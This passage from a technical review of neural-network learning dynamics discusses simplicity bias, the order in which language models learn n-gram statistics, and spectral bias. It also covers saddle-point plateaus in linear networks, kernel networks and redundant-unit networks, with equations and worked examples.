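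The U shape is compatible with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that networks retain the early linear classifier. They tested on real images, where the late network can use higher-order structure to reach the same correct answers. It can't do this on images without that structure. So the network keeps getting the same answers right on real images, but may no longer reach them the way it did early in training.

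The bias also appears outside classifiers. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that networks learning to remove noise from images use pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

### From the average answer to longer word sequences

A network may give every input the same answer before it uses even the class means. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a task with eight kinds of input, each with several correct labels arranged in a hierarchy. Linear and convolutional networks first moved towards the average of all the training labels. This average is the optimal constant solution, which has the lowest squared error of any answer that ignores the input.

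The main cause in linear networks is the bias term, an adjustable constant that a layer adds whatever its input. Take a single linear layer with one output and eight inputs that have nothing in common, so that $x_i\cdot x_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. With a bias term the tangent kernel is

$$K(x_i,x_j)=x_i\cdot x_j+1.$$

The eigenvalue is 9 for the direction in which all eight outputs move together and 1 for every other direction. The network therefore learns the average output nine times as fast as anything that distinguishes the inputs. Rubruck and colleagues prove that the average also comes first in deeper linear networks if the data have a suitable symmetry.

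Similar inputs have the same effect as a bias term. A convolutional network without bias terms still moved towards the average label early in training on ordinary MNIST digits. When Rubruck and colleagues removed all correlations between classes by copying each class of digit onto a separate part of a larger image, this early move disappeared.

People who learned the task over three days also chose the labels at the top of the hierarchy too often at first, as expected if they started by giving the average answer. The result was replicated in a second group. The similarity to networks is qualitative, and it doesn't show whether the cause in people is the learner or the stimuli.

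A language model's best constant answer is the frequency of each token in the training text. A token is a word or piece of a word, and an n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, so single tokens are unigrams and pairs are bigrams. Belrose and colleagues proved that if two collections of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to length $k$, the vectors that represent their tokens have the same statistics up to order $k$. The distributional simplicity bias therefore predicts that language models learn unigram frequencies first, then bigram frequencies, then those of longer n-grams.

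To test this, they generated text with the right unigram or bigram frequencies and no other structure, and measured the loss of Pythia models on it throughout training. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text, then rose until about step 1,024 and fell again. On images, the loss followed a U shape without this second fall. By the time the loss on text fell again, larger models could infer the statistics of a passage from its earlier tokens, and in the 12-billion-parameter model the loss was lower towards the end of each passage. In some of the smallest models, the loss rose again late in training.

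Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether the order depends on the transformer architecture. They compared 1,418 checkpoints, counting each random seed and training stage separately, from transformers and two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They correlated the log-probabilities that each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of words in natural sentences with those words' n-gram log-probabilities, for $n$ from 1 to 5.

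In all three architectures, the correlation peaked first for unigrams and then for successively longer n-grams. As the predictions came to match longer n-grams, their correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of different architectures trained on the same text agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.93. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. That figure describes only the outputs, so it doesn't show whether the models compute these three quantities internally. The averages can also hide sudden gains in particular skills, such as syntax.

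Other work looks for the same order inside the models or in text with controlled structure:

- Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Chang and Bergen (2025) as evidence about the mechanism. Chang and Bergen found that language models learn a bigram subnetwork early in training, a part of the network that predicts the next token from the current one.
- Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, located directions in the hidden states of two Pythia models that encode various properties of a word, and measured how strongly the gradient of the loss concentrates on each. Concentration on unigram and bigram probability rose from step 16. For parts of speech, names and word meanings it mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000.
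- Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built copies of a text collection that preserve interactions among tokens only up to a chosen number. Transformers stopped improving on interactions among few tokens while they were still learning those among many.

### Pixel correlations before phases

For images, a Fourier transform can separate second-order statistics from the rest. It expresses an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (the position of its peaks). If a pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, as in a texture, the amplitudes determine all correlations between pairs of pixels, and only the phases carry higher-order structure such as edges. Waves of every frequency have both an amplitude and a phase, so this split differs from the one between low and high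 frequencies in spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first.

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a two-layer network to tell pictures of cotton from pictures of lace. They tested it on images with the Fourier phases swapped between the two classes. At first the network did about as well on these as on the originals, so it was relying on amplitudes alone. Later it did worse on the swapped images than on the originals, which shows it had begun to use phases.

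Phases can be extremely hard to learn. Ricci and colleagues analysed a single neuron trained on inputs of $N$ numbers, with equal variance in every direction and class information only in the phases. They proved that SGD makes no progress with far fewer than $N^3$ examples and succeeds with somewhat more. For a 16-by-16 image, $N^3$ is about 17 million. On the real textures, however, the network began to use phases soon after it began to learn.

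In natural images, unlike in the model, amplitudes fall off steeply with frequency, so a few directions hold most of the variance. To test whether this matters, Ricci and colleagues trained networks on altered textures. When they set every amplitude to one, learning started much later. When they gave both classes the amplitudes of cotton, learning started sooner than with flat amplitudes, even though the amplitudes no longer distinguished the classes. A ResNet18 showed the same effect on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

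The proposed explanation is that large variance amplifies the signal in the phases. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the inputs along the wave with the informative phase. At the start of training, the useful part of the loss is of order $\lambda^2/N^2$, which is $1/N^2$ if $\lambda$ is of order one and $1/N$ if $\lambda$ grows like $\sqrt N$. In the second case, the number of examples needed should drop from about $N^3$ to little more than $N$. This drop is a conjecture, because the derivation leaves out one of the noise terms.

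A simulation with $N=300$ supports this. The neuron first turned towards all the high-variance directions, then kept only the informative ones. The first phase took about $10^5$ training steps, but the loss began to fall only after $10^6$. The network was therefore making progress during the plateau, as Gopalani and Hu's transformers did.

### Frequent patterns or simple ones

Biderman and colleagues object that networks might learn the most frequent patterns first, whatever their complexity. If nature, or the way people collect data, makes low-order patterns the most common, the result would look like a preference for simplicity. This objection applies to much of this evidence.

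The n-gram results cannot show whether networks learn short patterns first or common patterns first, because both hypotheses predict much the same order. Every n-gram occurs at least as often as any longer one that contains it. For example, "the" occurs at least as often as "of the".

How often a pattern appears in the data affects how fast a network learns it. Suppose the pattern that the earlier single-neuron network has to learn appears in only a share $p$ of the examples, and the input is zero in the rest. The loss becomes $\tfrac p2(1-au)^2$, which multiplies the speed of gradient flow by $p$. A pattern in 1% of examples therefore has a plateau 100 times as long as one in every example. Something similar seems to happen with facts. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work by Zucchet and colleagues in which language models learn facts after a long plateau, and how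 often different entities appear in the data affects that plateau.

Separating the two explanations requires data in which the complex pattern is the common one. One could train a network on strings of random bits that begin with a marker. After one marker the correct answer is the value of a particular bit, and after the other it is the parity of three particular bits, that is, whether an odd number of them are 1. The experimenter can then set the share of each kind of string freely:

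| Strings in the training data | Order if only frequency matters | Order if only simplicity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-bit strings more common | Single bit first | Single bit first |
| Equally common | No consistent order | Single bit first |
| Parity strings more common | Parity first | Single bit first |

Natural data resemble the first row, where the predictions are the same. If both factors matter, the experiment would show how much more common the parity strings must be for the network to learn the two rules at the same time. The two kinds of string should otherwise be alike, with equally varied inputs and the same loss for a wrong answer, because these also affect how fast the network learns.

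None of the experiments described here varies frequency and complexity independently. Ricci and colleagues' amplitude experiment comes closest, but it changes a signal's strength, not how often it occurs. Controlled changes to the training data would provide the strongest evidence, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, but researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

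Some existing results nevertheless count against frequency as the whole explanation. In the equal-variance model of Ricci and colleagues, the phase signal is present in every example of its class, yet SGD needs about $N^3$ examples to learn it. For an equally frequent signal in the covariance, SGD needs only about $N$ examples, apart from logarithmic factors. With $N = 100$ input values, the phase signal therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as many examples to learn.

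In Rubruck and colleagues' experiment with separated digits, the early move towards the average label disappeared even though the labels were as frequent as before, which suggests that label frequency alone did not cause it. Repetition in the training data also did not explain the repetitive early answers of Gopalani and Hu's transformers. These settings are small or idealized, and it remains open how far frequency explains the order in which networks learn from natural text and photographs.

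The order in which OpenFold, an open reimplementation of the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold2, learns fits none of the measures neatly. As Biderman and colleagues describe the OpenFold paper (Ahdritz and colleagues, 2024), the network seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another. Predictions from early in training are close to the final prediction projected onto fewer dimensions in the way that preserves as much of its spread as possible. Biderman and colleagues consider it unclear which of the known biases this reflects, or whether any theory could have predicted it.

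Frequency is an unlikely cause, since nearly every protein extends in all three dimensions. Learning in order of variance fits better and resembles what linear networks do. But those networks learn directions that are fixed across the whole dataset, whereas each protein has its own longest axis. The distributional simplicity bias concerns statistics of the inputs, while the flattening appears in the outputs.

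## Learning speeds set by singular values and eigenvalues

In natural data, it is hard to separate how common a pattern is from how simple it is. But for linear networks with at least two layers and for kernel methods, theorists can calculate the order of learning before training starts. In both cases, a matrix splits the task into separate components, and its singular values or eigenvalues (its spectrum) determine how fast the model learns each one. The two theories use different matrices, so they can predict opposite orders for the same task.

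### Two layers without an activation function

Without its activation function, a two-layer network computes $f(x)=W_2W_1x$, where $W_1$ holds the hidden weights and $W_2$ the output weights. A single matrix $W=W_2W_1$ could compute the same function, but using two layers changes the shape of the loss. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that a single map $W$ minimizes the squared error. Many pairs of matrices produce this map, and any other pair with zero gradient is a saddle point. At each saddle point, the network has learned some components of the task completely and others not at all, but the learned components are not the best set its width allows.

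Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how training crosses this surface. They assumed inputs whose directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The loss then depends on the data only through the matrix of average products introduced earlier, $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[y\,x^\top]=\sum_k s_k\,q_k r_k^\top$, and gradient flow becomes

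$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top(\Sigma-W_2W_1),\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=(\Sigma-W_2W_1)W_1^\top.$$

In general the components compete for the same hidden neurons. Saxe and colleagues removed the competition by choosing initial weights that give each component its own direction in the hidden layer. Two numbers then describe a component: the strength $a$ of the connection from $r_k$ into the hidden layer, and the strength $b$ of the connection from there to $q_k$. They obey

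$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

The output depends only on the product $u=ab$, and the network has learned the component when $u=s$. By the product rule, $du/dt=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. If $a$ and $b$ start equal they stay equal, so $a^2+b^2=2u$ and

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the initial strength. The curve is S-shaped. At first $u$ grows like $u_0e^{2st}$, which is too small to affect the loss, then it rises steeply and levels off at $s$. It reaches the halfway point at

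$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

The single-neuron network described earlier is the case $s=1$.

In a task with two components, $s=4$ and $s=1$, both starting from $u_0=0.0001$, the network has half-learned the first at about $t=1.3$ and the second at about $t=4.6$. The loss is $\tfrac12(4-u_1)^2+\tfrac12(1-u_2)^2$. The last column of the table gives the loss of a single-layer network on the same task.

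| Time | $u_1$ (target 4) | $u_2$ (target 1) | Loss, two layers | Loss, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 7.43 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 3.21 | 0.002 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 4.6 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

The two-layer network's loss starts at 8.5, stalls near 0.5 once the network has learned the stronger component, and then falls to zero. The plateau occurs as the network passes close to one of Baldi and Hornik's saddle points.

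The single-layer network has no plateau. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) point out in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that each of its components follows $s(1-e^{-t})$, where $s$ is the component's singular value. Every component is half-learned at $t=0.69$, so the singular value determines the component's final size but not how fast it is learned. With two layers, the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other, so a component speeds up as it grows, and a larger $s$ makes it grow faster.

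### What sets the length of a plateau

As in the single-neuron network, smaller initial weights lengthen the plateaus but not the drops, whose length depends only on $s$. Reducing the initial strength in the example from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-12}$ moves the halfway times from 1.3 and 4.6 to 3.6 and 13.8.

Making the initial weights smaller has little effect on the ratio between the times of successive stages. The second halfway time is 3.5 times the first at $u_0=10^{-4}$ and 3.8 times the first at $10^{-12}$, and this ratio stays below 4, the ratio of the singular values. The times of successive stages can differ by orders of magnitude only if the singular values do.

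A network learns components with similar singular values in one stage unless its initial weights are extremely small. According to Zhang and colleagues, if random initial weights have size $\epsilon$, then when the weights along the strongest direction reach order one, those along the next direction have size of order $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the singular values of the two directions. With $\epsilon=0.01$, this is about 0.03 if $s_2$ is a quarter of $s_1$, but about 0.63 if $s_2$ is nine tenths of $s_1$, in which case the network learns both components at almost the same time.

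Extra layers make the wait much more sensitive to the initial weights. For $N$ layers that start with equal strengths, Saxe and colleagues (2013) derived

$$\frac{du}{dt}=N\,u^{\,2-2/N}\,(s-u).$$

This gives an exponential curve for $N=1$ and an S-shaped curve for $N=2$. If $s=1$ and each layer starts at a strength of 0.01, the halfway time is 4.6 with two layers and about 100 with three. The delay depends on the small start as well as the depth. When the product of the layers starts at order one and the learning rate suits the depth, very deep linear networks need only a limited number of extra steps.

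Baldi noted that saddle points at lower loss have fewer escape directions and suggested that this makes them harder to leave. In the exact solution, escape time depends less on the number of directions than on the strength of the strongest one. The plateau at 0.5 is long because the remaining component has $s=1$. These results assume plain gradient descent. An optimizer that evens out the singular values of each weight update can change the order in which components are learned.

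Saxe and colleagues (2013) tested the solution on 32 uncorrelated inputs, each with 1,000 output features. They trained a linear network from small random weights, so its components did compete, and a second network with the S-shaped activation function tanh. Both followed the predicted curves reasonably well, with some delay. The tanh result is limited support because tanh is nearly linear for the small inputs it receives early in such a run. Saxe and colleagues expected the agreement to depend on the problem.

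### Where the singular values come from

In the linear theory, a gap between the data's singular values produces a plateau. Saxe and colleagues (2018) showed that hierarchical categories can create such a gap. In their model of such data, each property passes down a family tree and has a small chance of changing along every branch. Broad distinctions between items then have larger singular values than fine ones, so a two-layer linear network learns the broad ones first.

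Suppose, for example, that a network receives a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose as input and has to list its properties. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The strongest component contains what all four share. The next separates animals from plants, and the last two separate bird from fish and tree from flower. The strengths of the four components are in the ratio 2.6 : 1.7 : 1 : 1.

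Once the network has learned the first two components, it gives the salmon a score of 0.5 for flying, because it does not yet distinguish the salmon from the bird. The score returns to zero when it learns that difference. Saxe and colleagues derive such temporary errors from the theory and compare them to children's belief that worms have bones. The total loss falls throughout, even while this error grows. A single-layer network started from zero never makes this kind of error.

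The order from broad to fine comes from these data, not from linear networks in general. If categories in the middle of the hierarchy, such as birds and fish, differ enough from each other, the middle level has the larger singular values and the network learns it first.

This kind of theory may suit language models better than networks with one output, because language models have many outputs, one for each token. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports simulations on the matrix of logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each next token. Larger singular values grew first, both with squared error and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. They settled at their final values with squared error but kept growing in the same order with cross-entropy. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis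 of a model similar to word2vec, which learns one vector for each word. That model learns the components of a word co-occurrence matrix one after another. Linearity does little to limit a model of this kind, because a linear map can give each word any output. It is a greater limitation when a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

### From changing rates to fixed ones

The two-layer equation also contains a kernel regime. The difference $c=a^2-b^2$ stays constant during training, and so

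$$\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

When $c=0$, learning follows the S-shaped curve. If one layer starts much larger than the other, the square root hardly changes. For $c=100$ and $s=4$, it rises only from 100 to 100.3, and every component approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, so the same network trained on the same data learns without stages.

The square root is an eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, computed at the current weights. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, write the earlier kernel equation for squared error as

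$$\frac{de}{dt}=-M e,$$

where $e$ is the difference between the network's function and the target. The equation holds exactly for any network under gradient flow if $M$ is the tangent kernel at the current weights, which stays fixed only in the kernel regime. In the S-shaped case, the eigenvalue for a component is $2u$, which starts near zero and grows to $2s$.

When $M$ is fixed, its eigenfunctions $\phi_k$ take the place of the singular directions. Write the target as $\sum_k\beta_k\phi_k$ and start from a network that outputs zero. Each component again decays exponentially at the rate $\lambda_k$, and the population loss is

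$$L(t)=\tfrac12\sum_k \beta_k^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ determines when component $k$ disappears from the error, and the coefficient $\beta_k$ determines how much the loss falls when it does. When the eigenvalues are widely spaced, the loss curve looks like a staircase only on a logarithmic time axis, because the problem is convex.

Doubling every target value would distinguish the two theories. It doubles the singular values, so the linear network reaches each stage in about half the time. The kernel method's loss becomes four times as large throughout training, but its timing doesn't change. Strengthening only one component can make the linear network learn it first, whereas in the kernel method it makes that component's drop in loss larger without changing the order.

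### Spectral bias

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) tested for spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves that complete 5, 10, and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. Every training step used all 200 evenly spaced data points, so there was no sampling noise. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first.

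Rahaman and colleagues then made the fastest wave ten times as large as the slowest. The network still learned the slow waves first, relative to each wave's size. This is the order expected from a fixed kernel, and the opposite of the order expected if the largest parts of the target always came first. It does not show that the network was in the kernel regime. Rahaman and colleagues instead proposed that fast waves need large weights, and that gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually. When they measured the weights, they found that the weights did grow as the network fitted faster waves.

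Computing frequencies directly is impractical for images, which have hundreds of input numbers, so Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the labels of MNIST digits. Slow waves harmed the network's performance on held-out digits, but fast waves barely affected its best performance. That peak came early, when the network had learned the true labels but not yet the added noise, so early stopping works well against fast noise.

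The kernel regime gives an exact version of spectral bias in simple cases. If inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel are sine and cosine waves, and for a two-layer ReLU network the eigenvalues fall as the inverse square of the frequency. A wave with twice the frequency therefore takes four times as long to learn.

Real inputs are not spread evenly. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, studied inputs on a circle with different densities in different regions. In a region of constant density $p$, they found that the eigenfunctions satisfy

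$$\phi''=-\frac{p}{\pi\lambda}\,\phi.$$

The solutions are waves of frequency $\kappa=\sqrt{p/(\pi\lambda)}$, so $\lambda=p/(\pi\kappa^2)$ and the learning time grows as $\kappa^2/p$. A wave in a region with a quarter of the data density takes as long to learn as a wave of twice the frequency in the denser region. In this model, the order of learning therefore depends on both how common the examples are and how simple the function is. For inputs on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, experiments by Basri and colleagues suggest a learning time of order $\kappa^d/p$.

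Uneven data also complicate early stopping. In one of their runs, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow part of the target where data were sparse. By then it had fitted most of the fast part where data were dense. If the fast part had been noise, no single stopping time would have suited both regions. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias towards low frequencies also holds for more general uneven data, and notes that most real training sets are highly clustered.

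The shape of the region that contains the data also affects how easily a network learns a function. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and defined the target by position along the curve. The network learned high-frequency waves more easily when the flower had more petals. The network receives coordinates in the plane, and a function that changes rapidly along a winding curve can change slowly across the plane.

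These results make "low frequency" a relative term. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias relative to a chosen operator. A network has the bias if, when its error is expanded in the operator's eigenfunctions, the lower-frequency components decay faster. If the operator is the network's own fixed kernel and its eigenvalues define the frequency ranking, this is true by construction. Finding spectral bias is therefore informative only when the eigenfunctions learned first are also simple by some independent standard, as slowly varying waves are.

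### Polynomials in high dimensions

For high-dimensional inputs, polynomial degree can serve as that standard. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, studied $d$-dimensional inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere and kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs. Some fully connected networks have tangent kernels of this type.

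Such a kernel treats all directions alike, so all polynomials that belong purely to degree $\ell$ have the same eigenvalue $\lambda_\ell$. There are about $d^\ell/\ell!$ independent polynomials of this kind. Call their exact number $N_\ell$. The eigenvalues of a kernel add up to its average value $K(x,x)$, so if that value is 1,

$$\sum_\ell N_\ell\lambda_\ell=1\quad\text{and hence}\quad \lambda_\ell\le \frac{1}{N_\ell}\approx\frac{\ell!}{d^\ell}.$$

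Learning degree $\ell$ therefore takes time of at least order $d^\ell$. For $d=100$, $N_\ell$ is 100 for degree one, 5,049 for degree two and 171,600 for degree three. The gaps between these eigenvalues come from the number of dimensions, whereas in the linear theory the gaps between singular values have to come from the data.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that for large $d$, a kernel method trained on the population loss for a time between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$ learns the best approximation of degree $\ell$ and almost nothing beyond it. If it is instead trained on between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$ examples, it never gets past degree $\ell$, however long it trains.

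Suppose $d=100$ and there are 30,000 examples, which is between $d^2$ and $d^3$. As a rough guide, the model learns the linear part of the target at times above 100 and the quadratic part at times above 10,000. At times well beyond 30,000, the training loss is close to zero because the model has memorized its examples, including their noise. The test loss hardly changes, because memorizing alters the function very little on average over new inputs. The model never learns the cubic part, which it would learn after a time of about a million if it had unlimited data. In simulations with moderate $d$, the steps are less sharp, and they sharpen as $d$ grows.

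If the target doesn't change under cyclic shifts of the input coordinates, building the same symmetry into the kernel reduces the number of examples needed to learn the target's degree-$\ell$ part by a factor of about $d$. Training time still grows as $d^\ell$.

### Where the two theories fail

A linear network can learn only linear functions, so the linear theory cannot predict when a network will learn a curve, a parity or an interaction between two inputs. The theory also explains learning in several stages only when the network has several outputs. As Berthier and colleagues point out, with one output the matrix $\Sigma$ has a single row and only one nonzero singular value. Under the assumptions of the exact solution, that allows only one plateau and one drop. Inputs with unequal variances can add slow phases after the drop, but not a second saddle point.

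The kernel theory handles nonlinear targets and single outputs, but its learning order doesn't depend on the target. This makes it a poor guide when the target has structure that a network could discover. For example, the kernels that Ghosh and colleagues study need on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn a cubic function in $d$ dimensions, or a million when $d = 100$, even if the function depends on only one hidden direction. In the scenario that Berthier and colleagues propose for networks that learn features, the number of examples needed for such a function grows only in proportion to $d$, and the learning time doesn't grow with $d$. Both theories predict that the network learns polynomials in order of degree, so the mechanisms can be distinguished by how the examples or time needed grow with $d$, but not by the order alone.

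The assumption of evenly spread inputs is also far from realistic. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input numbers. The square of that is about 9.4 million, far more than the 50,000 photographs in the training set, so if the photographs were spread evenly over a sphere, such a kernel could learn only a linear function from them. Yet the method with fixed random features mentioned earlier reached 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above what linear classifiers achieve. Either the uneven spread of real images or the structure built into that method must reduce the number of examples needed, and probably both do.

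Atanasov and colleagues saw the kernel change during the plateau in some networks, before the loss fell, which is direct evidence against a fixed kernel in those networks. Simon and colleagues conclude that fixed-kernel models often overestimate how many examples a network needs. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) stays close to the fixed-kernel regime, so kernel theory may be more accurate for fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

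When the kernel can change during training, its initial eigenvalues no longer determine the order of learning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose that noise in training changes the kernel so that the network learns smooth functions fastest. By their own account, this effect disappears without noise, so it cannot explain why Rahaman and colleagues saw networks learn low-frequency components first when they used every example at every step.

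## Saddle points at which a large network acts like a small one

Nonlinear networks with one output can stall and speed up several times during training. The exact linear theory doesn't explain this, because it allows a network with one output at most one plateau. A fixed kernel doesn't explain it either, because the training loss under a fixed kernel never starts to fall faster. One explanation relies on the fact that, in most architectures, a layer adds up the contributions of many interchangeable units. A wide network can therefore compute exactly what a narrower one would, and some of the states in which it does so are saddle points.

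### Interchangeable neurons

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged. If two neurons have exactly the same weights, they also have the same gradient, so gradient flow never separates them. Nearly identical neurons separate slowly, and until they do, the pair can do little more than a single neuron.

In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla analysed this kind of delay in networks that learn from the outputs of another, fixed network. For a long time, every neuron in the learning network resembled all the neurons in the fixed one about equally. The error fell again only when the neurons specialized and each began to match a different neuron in the fixed network. In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari traced such plateaus to the shape of the loss, which has families of zero-gradient points wherever a network contains a redundant neuron.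 Later work, cited by Rawal and DeWeese (2026) in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, found that the length and visibility of a plateau also depended strongly on the covariance of the inputs.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang and colleagues extended this analysis from hidden neurons to other kinds of unit. They write the output of a layer as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i\,\phi(x;u_i),$$

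where a unit $\phi$ can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that the network applies at every position in an image) or an attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs side by side). Other layers can come before and after this one.

Their starting point is that a zero-gradient point of a narrow network reappears in every wider network of the same architecture. The reason is easiest to see with ordinary neurons and squared error. Write $e=y-f(x)$ for the error on an input. The slopes of the loss are

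$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[e\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x)\bigr],\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=-a_i\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e\,\sigma'(u_i\cdot x)\,x\bigr].$$

Suppose the slopes of the loss with respect to the incoming and output weights are zero for every neuron in the narrow network. We can add a neuron with the same incoming weights as an existing one and split the old output weight between the two, for example 2 into 1.5 and 0.5, without changing the function or $e$. The slopes for the two output weights then equal the old neuron's slope, and the slopes for the incoming weights are 0.75 and 0.25 times the old ones, so all of them are still zero. A wider network can therefore stall even at the best solution of a network too small for the task, where the remaining loss is large.

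Some kinds of unit allow further constructions:

- If a unit with zero weights outputs nothing, the wider network can simply contain such a silent unit.
- If the unit is a ReLU neuron, the new neuron's incoming weights can be any positive multiple of the old one's.
- If the unit is linear in its weights, the new unit can combine the weights of several old ones.

Fukumizu and Amari had already found the identical copy and the silent unit. Zhang and colleagues added proportional and combined units. The saddle points their networks visited in simulations contained silent, proportional or combined units, and none required the identical-copy construction.

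Gradient flow would never escape a zero-gradient point of this kind if it were a local minimum. Baldi and Hornik's result shows that, in two-layer linear networks, such a point is not a local minimum when the narrow network is too small for the task. In general architectures, such points are saddles under mild conditions.

### Staying narrow while moving

Zhang and colleagues use invariant manifolds to explain why training should pass near these saddle points, which their existence alone doesn't explain. An invariant manifold is a smooth set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. For example, the settings in which two neurons have equal weights form an invariant manifold, because gradient flow keeps those weights equal. Likewise, silent units stay silent, proportional ReLU neurons stay proportional, and linear units that are combinations of one another remain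 so.

On such a manifold, a narrower network could compute the same function. For example, if a second ReLU neuron has incoming and outgoing weights twice those of the first, it contributes $2\times2=4$ times as much to the output. A single neuron with the first one's incoming weights and five times its output weight could therefore replace both. Each relation of this kind reduces the number of neurons needed by one.

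Zhang and colleagues propose measuring simplicity by the number of effective units, which is the smallest number of units with which the architecture could express the network's current function. In a linear network, this is the rank of the input–output matrix, or the number of independent components it contains. In a ReLU network, more effective units allow more kinks in the function. The units are kernels in convolutional layers and heads in attention layers. The measure depends on the architecture. For example, the function $x^2$ needs one neuron if the activation function squares its input, but no finite number of ReLU neurons can reproduce it everywhere.

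A stage of training then starts near a saddle point with $h$ effective units. A small displacement breaks one relation, for instance by giving a silent unit slightly nonzero weights. This puts the network on a manifold with $h+1$ effective units, where it stays until it approaches the next zero-gradient point. If that point is also a saddle, the process repeats. The loss plateaus while the network slowly leaves each saddle, then drops as the network moves toward the next zero-gradient point.

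Zhang and colleagues simulated six two-layer architectures with small initial weights, including ReLU, convolutional and attention models. In each case the loss stalled when the network had one effective unit, then fell to its final value when it had two.

This picture does not explain why units join one or a few at a time. Random initial weights are not exactly on any of these manifolds, and a random displacement from a saddle would break many relations at once.

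### Two causes of separate stages

Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms, both of which start from small weights.

When units are linear in their weights, the separation between learning stages comes from the data. As in the linear-network solution, the direction with the largest singular value outgrows the others, so all the units soon point nearly the same way. A network with hundreds of active neurons then acts like a network with one. After the first drop in loss, the process repeats on the part of the task that the network has not yet learned.

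In units that are quadratic in their weights, the initial weights can separate the stages even if the data do not. An example is a head in linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax step, which turns scores into proportions. The output of a head is a product of three kinds of weight, called key, query and value weights. If all three have the same size $v$, the gradient of each is proportional to the product of the other two, so in suitable units

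$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^2,\qquad v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}.$$

A larger unit grows faster relative to its size, so a small initial lead becomes a large one. Under the exponential law $dv/dt=v$, by contrast, the ratio between two units' sizes never changes. The table compares two units whose starting sizes differ by a fifth, giving the size of the smaller unit when the larger one reaches 1.

| Growth law | Starting sizes 0.010 and 0.008 | Starting sizes 0.0010 and 0.0008 |
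|---|---|---|
| $dv/dt=v$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $dv/dt=v^2$ | 0.038 | 0.0040 |

Under the quadratic law, the smaller unit still contributes almost nothing when the larger one begins to matter, so the network acts as if it had about one unit. Smaller initial weights make the separation between the two units sharper.

According to Zhang and colleagues, stages caused by the data lead to low-rank weights, with each learned direction spread over many units, while stages caused by initialization lead to sparse weights, with a few large units and the rest near zero. Sparse networks should be easier to prune, that is, to remove units from after training to save computation.

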